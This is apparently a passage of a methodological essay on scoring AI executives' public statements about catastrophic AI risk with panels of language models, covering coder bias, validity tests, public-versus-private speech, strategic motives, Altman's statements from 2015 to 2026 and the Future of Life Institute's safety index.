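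|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.2 | +1.3 | +1.15 | +1.2 |
| B | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| C | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.45 | −0.4 |

The true gap between leaders A and B is 0.8. Averaging all three models preserves it because every leader gets the same boost. Leaving out each leader's own model shrinks the gap to 0.65, because this removes the severe model B's score for leader B but not for leader A. The researcher then has to estimate each model's severity from the remaining scores and correct for it, as in the last column. The corrected version is better in practice because real models are unlikely to favour their own leaders by equal amounts.

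A simpler option is to use only models whose developers have no leader in the study. If one such model scores everybody, its severity is the same for all the leaders and cancels out of every comparison. Models from the French company Mistral might qualify in a study of American executives. But such a model isn't necessarily neutral, as the Qwen agent's preference for Anthropic's labels showed, and it may have learned the same reputations from the same articles. In Gara's panel, American and Chinese models disagreed with each other only slightly more than models from the same country did, by at most 0.29 points on the 21-point scale. This eases the worry about national bias, but it also means that adding a Chinese model may add little independent judgment.

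Of these options, only human labels of masked passages can reveal a misreading that all the models share, and the researcher can use the same labels to correct the scores. Disagreement between models is only a rough guide to which passages people should check. In the study by Corti and Siraj, it correlated at 0.36 to 0.43 with the models' distance from the experts, so part of the human sample has to come from passages on which all the models agree.

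## Checking whether the scores track what leaders believe

Human coders and a panel of models might all agree that Altman sounded calmer about AI risk in 2025 than in 2015. That would settle what he expressed in each year, but not whether he had become calmer or only begun to sound calmer. To draw conclusions about belief, a researcher has to check that the score captures the expressed position and also that the expressed position tracks the belief, which is much harder to check.

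### Checking the score itself

A model can match people's labels on most statements while applying a different definition of a category from the codebook's. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, saw little evidence on whether models follow written definitions, so they assembled three real codebooks, covering protests, political violence and manifestos, with the original texts and human labels. They recommend testing a model's basic abilities on the codebook before measuring its accuracy, and studying its errors before training it further. For AI risk, a researcher could have the model code the same statements under two definitions of catastrophe, one starting at 50 deaths and the other at a million. Some labels should change, and if none do, the model is probably not using the written definition.

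A good score should also agree with other measures of the same thing, such as experts' ratings of the same passages. Noise in both measures limits how closely they can agree:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\text{rel}_x \times \text{rel}_y}$$

Here $\text{rel}_x$ and $\text{rel}_y$ are the reliabilities, meaning the share of each measure's variation that isn't noise. If the reliabilities were 0.7 and 0.6, a true correlation of 0.9 would appear as 0.58, so a middling correlation is not necessarily a failure. A very high correlation can be a bad sign if both the coders and the experts knew who was speaking, because both groups may have been rating the speakers' reputations.

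The score should also predict something the researcher didn't use to build it. Walker, Schafer and Young (1999), in *Presidential Operational Codes and Foreign Policy Conflicts in the Post-Cold War World*, coded beliefs from the public speeches of George Bush and Bill Clinton and looked for links between those beliefs and how each president managed foreign conflicts. A study of executives could use scores from statements made before 2026 to predict which companies would support a safety bill in 2026.

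The small number of companies makes such a test weak. Suppose four of eight companies support the bill. By luck alone, the four highest-scoring leaders would run the four supporting companies one time in 70, but at least three of those leaders would run supporting companies 24% of the time. Even a perfect prediction wouldn't establish sincerity, since a single business strategy could produce both the speeches and the lobbying.

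### Inferring beliefs at a distance

Political psychologists have worked on this problem for decades, because heads of government seldom agree to be tested. Their best-known method is operational code analysis, which grew out of Leites's work on the Soviet leadership. In 1969 Alexander George organized Leites's approach into ten questions about a leader's beliefs. Five concern the nature of political life, such as whether it is mainly harmonious or marked by conflict, and five concern how one should act, such as how to handle risk.

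Kostoulas (2019), in *The Public and Private Beliefs of Margaret Thatcher*, a student thesis at Leiden University, explains how software now answers these questions from a speech. The program finds the verbs and records whether the speaker or somebody else is acting. It then rates each action from −3 for punishing to +3 for rewarding, with threats at −2, opposition at −1, support at +1 and promises at +2. It ignores neutral verbs. The simplest index is the balance between friendly and hostile actions:

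$$\text{balance} = \frac{\text{cooperative} - \text{hostile}}{\text{cooperative} + \text{hostile}}$$

In an invented speech, a president describes 40 actions by other countries, 26 cooperative and 14 hostile, and 60 by the president's own country, 48 cooperative and 12 hostile. The balance is +0.30 for other countries and +0.60 for the president's own. An analyst would conclude that this president sees the world as fairly friendly and prefers cooperation.

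Inferring leaders' beliefs from the scores assumes that public speech reveals how the speaker sees the world. The security site War on the Rocks published an analysis of Vladimir Putin's speeches and interviews that makes this assumption only "to some extent". Speakers may instead choose their words to create a desired image, which psychologists call impression management.

Renshon (2009) tested the assumption on John F. Kennedy. By Kostoulas's account, Renshon coded Kennedy's official speeches from the summer of 1962 and transcripts of his private discussions from the same period. Because both sets came from one person in one period, they differed mainly in whether he was speaking publicly or privately. The public and private scores were "remarkably similar".

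A second test compared Saddam Hussein's public statements with recordings of his private meetings, which American forces captured after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. His view of the world was hostile in both, but he used more qualified language in private, with more words like "possibility" and fewer like "certainly". This matters for a study of AI risk, which depends on hedges, because an executive's hedges could differ between public and private even if their general outlook is the same.

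Other results are less clear. During the Cuban missile crisis, a few months after the period Renshon studied, Kennedy's coded beliefs differed between sources, and he was at first belligerent in private. Kostoulas compared nine public speeches by Thatcher with six texts classed as private and found a significant difference on only one of 16 indices, but six texts are too few to establish that the other 15 were the same. On the friendliness of the political world, Thatcher scored 0.38 in public and 0.49 in private, a gap of 0.11 with a margin of error of about ±0.23. The private texts also included interviews, on the theory that spontaneous answers are less calculated. Interviews would not work as private material for a chief executive, because investors watch them.

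Renshon's result applies only partly to executives. It makes it less likely that leaders' public speech is purely a performance. However, an operational code measures a broad attitude towards conflict and cooperation, while a study of AI risk needs to measure how likely a leader thinks a catastrophe is and how bad they think it would be. A president could have the same code in public and in private while giving aides a much higher probability of nuclear war than he gave the public.

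Executives also have incentives that a president doesn't, such as selling shares. Researchers have no archive of executives' private meetings. They may obtain leaked memos or messages released in a lawsuit, but someone selected those, often to embarrass the speaker. Where such records exist, a study can copy Renshon's design by coding private texts and public statements from the same months under the same codebook, with names and settings masked. Even Kennedy's private discussions may have included some performance, because he had installed the recording system himself.

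### Sincere concern or strategy

A warning is evidence of concern only to the extent that a worried leader is more likely to give it than an unworried one. In terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{worried} \mid \text{warning})}{P(\text{unworried} \mid \text{warning})} = \frac{P(\text{worried})}{P(\text{unworried})} \times \frac{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{worried})}{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{unworried})}$$

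Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worried leader would warn about AI risk in 80% of major interviews, and an unworried leader who gains from warnings would do so in 60%. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that a leader was worried should raise that to only 57% after hearing a warning in one interview. If warning were against the leader's interests, so that a worried leader did it 40% of the time and an unworried one 10%, the same person should move to 80%. Ten interviews built on the same talking points provide little more evidence than one, so multiplying the odds by the same ratio for each interview would overstate the evidence.

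The two readings therefore differ largely over whether warnings help or hurt the people who give them. Obsolete's essay, from late 2024, makes the best case that they hurt. It argues that if talk of extinction were good for technology companies, many of their leaders would talk about it, but it found only one current head of a very large technology company, Musk, who explicitly called AI an existential risk. When a television interviewer asked Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, about extinction, he called for regulation but didn't address the question.

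That argument assumes that all the companies would gain from the same message. A reader disputes this in a comment published with the essay. The reader suggests that OpenAI could benefit from the idea that powerful models are too dangerous to release openly, while Microsoft's GitHub depends on open software and benefits from the opposite idea. Silence at Apple or Amazon would then be weak evidence about whether warnings benefit OpenAI.

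The essay also quotes an employee of a leading AI company who had discussed the matter "with basically everyone relevant in very private settings" and found that it was "usually" a genuine concern. But this is a summary of other people's views by one anonymous person who works for one of the companies.

Evidence for the strategic reading is mostly about who would benefit. A technology that might transform or end the world sounds valuable to investors. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, writes that executives' predictions about lost jobs "may help justify" some companies' high valuations, but this concerns jobs rather than catastrophe and doesn't establish what anyone intended. Engineers who fear AI may also be drawn to a company that shares their fears. Obsolete replies that AI companies "definitely don't" need doomsday fears to attract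 investors and engineers any more, which leaves open whether they once did.

The strategic reading has better support in companies' dealings with regulators. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, an earlier attempt at binding safety rules, according to Obsolete. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that these endorsements would take effect only if well-resourced rivals in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time and on verifiable terms. None of the companies promised to go first. An unworried company could easily give such an endorsement, but a worried one might insist on the same condition because it believed that pausing alone would only hand the lead to somebody less careful.

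Reassurance can be strategic too, and there is more direct evidence of a motive for it. According to Metz's book, which Obsolete quotes, Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014 hoping to get him to tone down his warnings, and did not want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would "do the world harm". If that account is right, discounting only the warnings would bias a study towards the people who reassure.

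In April 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, openly asked the industry to change how it talks. As Angelo reports, he told the *San Francisco Standard* that parts of the discussion were "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". He wanted companies to explain why AI would be "really good" for people, and criticized both utopian predictions and "doomers". The phrase "Tone down the rhetoric" in the photo caption of Angelo's article is a paraphrase. A week earlier, a man had allegedly thrown a firebomb at the gate of Altman's home, and police found a manifesto warning that AI would cause human extinction. An NBC News poll had found that 26% of American voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively.

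Lehane may have been worried about violence, public opinion or both. Either worry could explain a drop in the concern OpenAI's executives expressed after April 2026, even if their beliefs stayed the same. Researchers should record that date, along with other events that could change what a company wants its leaders to say, before looking at the scores.

### Altman from 2015 to 2026

A speaker's average can fall because the speaker expresses less concern in every venue or because the mix of venues changes. If $w_v$ is the share of statements from venue *v* and $y_v$ is the average score there, the change between two years splits exactly into two parts:

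$$\Delta \bar{y} = \sum_v \bar{w}_v\, \Delta y_v + \sum_v \bar{y}_v\, \Delta w_v$$

where $\bar{w}_v$ and $\bar{y}_v$ are averages over the two years. In an invented example, half of a leader's statements in the first year come from essays, which average +1.2, and half from investor events, which average +0.2. In the second year only a fifth come from essays, now averaging +1.0, and the investor events still average +0.2. The overall score falls from 0.70 to 0.36. Of that drop of 0.34, only 0.07 comes from calmer essays, and 0.27 comes from the leader spending more time with investors.

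Altman's record is long enough to allow a few comparisons between statements he made in the same kind of venue. The quotations come from the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 evidence sheet, the 2026 index and Obsolete.

| Venue | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | February 2015: superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | 2025: living through the arrival of superintelligence will feel "impressive but manageable" |
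| OpenAI posts | 2023: the company will proceed as if the risks are "existential" | June 2026: endorses the option to slow or pause, on conditions |
| Congress | 2023: calls for federal licensing and outside audits | 2025: requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI |
| Interviews | January 2023: "lights out for all of us" | November 2023: "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" |

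The blog posts are the best evidence that Altman's expressed position on catastrophe softened, because he chose the subject and the words both times. A coder can also record the reason he gives for optimism in the 2025 post, that society is "resilient, creative, and adapts quickly". His two appearances before Congress show a reversal on policy, but someone could become more afraid of AI and still oppose licensing, for example because they fear China would take the lead.

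The company posts don't show a simple retreat from concern about AI risk. Altman wrote the June 2026 post with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and its support for slowing down, though conditional, is hard to describe as reassurance. In an unsigned post from November 2025, OpenAI also said that it treats the risks of superintelligence as "potentially catastrophic". The rule that a text counts as a leader's only if the leader is its named author excludes that post from Altman's series. Including it would make him appear more worried in 2025.

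The two interview remarks are ten months apart and differ about as much as blog posts written ten years apart. With one statement per venue and period, nobody can tell a trend from a speaker's ordinary variation. A proper study would need perhaps a dozen for each.

Comparing statements from the same venue also doesn't keep the audience constant. In February 2015, Altman's blog had no OpenAI investors among its readers because OpenAI didn't exist. By 2025, he was writing the same blog as head of one of the world's most closely watched companies. Obsolete says the founders' statements from a decade ago were probably close to their real views. That seems reasonable for the February post, but it is a less safe assumption for June 2015, when Altman was already helping to set up OpenAI and followed his prediction about the end of the world with the remark that "there'll be great companies" in the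 meantime.

If only Altman's audience had changed, his position should have softened mainly where the new audience was listening. If his belief had changed, his position should have softened everywhere, including among old friends and colleagues. But a disciplined speaker who adopted a new message would also use it everywhere in public. Better coding can't separate these last two explanations because they predict the same public record, though private statements from the same months might. Obsolete suggests that commercial pressure may be the cause, but also that the founders' views may have changed as they watched AI develop.

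### Comparing scores with expert grades

The Future of Life Institute already publishes an index that might serve as a second measure. Its July 2026 edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to June 3. Staff gathered public documents, press reports and survey answers into a sheet for each area. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged them. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators. It also kept individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how well the experts agreed.

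The November 2025 sheet on extreme risks pairs each verdict on a company's leaders with a few quotations. It usually puts new material above a recap of the previous edition, which is why Musk's warning from 2014 was still part of the evidence 11 years later. The sheet omits how many statements the staff read and how they chose among them. The quotations work well as examples, but an average of them would mean little.

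The published grades also cover much more than leaders' statements. Whether leaders acknowledge catastrophic risks is one of ten indicators for information sharing, alongside others such as publishing a model's hidden instructions and reporting incidents. In 2026 Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and xAI a D. Musk is one of the most outspoken people in the industry on AI risk, so a text score could be accurate even if it ranked him far higher than xAI ranks on information sharing.

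The institute's verdicts on how often leaders discuss extreme risks would be a better comparison. They describe salience, so a researcher should compare them with the share of a speaker's text that concerns risk, not with the speaker's stance. The result would still be rough, because with nine companies an observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.9. Part of any agreement would also be circular if the study coded the same quotations that the institute's staff had read.

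The index reported in 2026, as one of its main findings, that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Reviewers contrasted Hassabis's public messages with Google DeepMind's parent company, which they called "largely uncooperative on policy". They cited OpenAI's opposition to the California safety bill that later passed, its reversal on an Illinois bill within a month, and its connection to a political fundraising group. They also saw a gap between Musk's statements and xAI's.

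This is good evidence that a leader's words are a poor guide to what the company will do, but much weaker evidence that the leader is insincere. Hassabis doesn't run Google, and a worried executive can lose an argument with the parent company, the board or the lobbyists. Musk controls xAI, so the gap between his words and the company's actions is harder to excuse, although he personally supported SB 1047.

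The institute also promotes its own policy position. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The index's indicators include endorsing that statement and answering the institute's survey. A company whose leaders consider catastrophe likely but oppose a ban could therefore lose credit for a disagreement over policy. Outside experts assign the grades, but the institute chose them, and one, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk. The index acknowledges that panelists' backgrounds shape their judgments. The grades may still be right, but they are the opinions of informed people with views on the question, so a text score shouldn't have to match them to be valid.

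### What a study should report

A study should publish the result of the definition test and the agreement, with a margin of error, between its scores and experts' ratings of the same masked passages. It should report scores separately for each venue and show how much of any change over time comes from calmer statements and how much from a different mix of venues. If the researcher used the scores to predict something, the study should say whether the prediction was recorded beforehand. It should compare private texts separately and say who released them and why. Actions and open-letter signatures can serve as outside checks. Katagiri and Min, who studied documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63, concluded that actions shaped White House perceptions more than words did.

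The conclusions should then go no further than the evidence. The table shows wording for an imaginary leader, A.

| Evidence | Wording it can support |
|---|---|
| Reliable codes from one venue | "A expressed less concern in interviews in 2025 than in 2023." |
| The same change in every venue | "A's expressed position softened, and a different mix of venues doesn't explain it." |
| Matching private statements from the same months | "A's public statements were consistent with what A told colleagues." |
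| Public statements that predicted later conduct | "A's statements were a useful guide to what the company did." |

None of these sentences begins with "A believes". A writer can also imply a motive through the choice of verb without noticing. The Future of Life Institute wrote that Altman "appears to have tempered his warnings", which suggests that he held something back. "Expressed less concern" would describe the same quotations without implying a reason.
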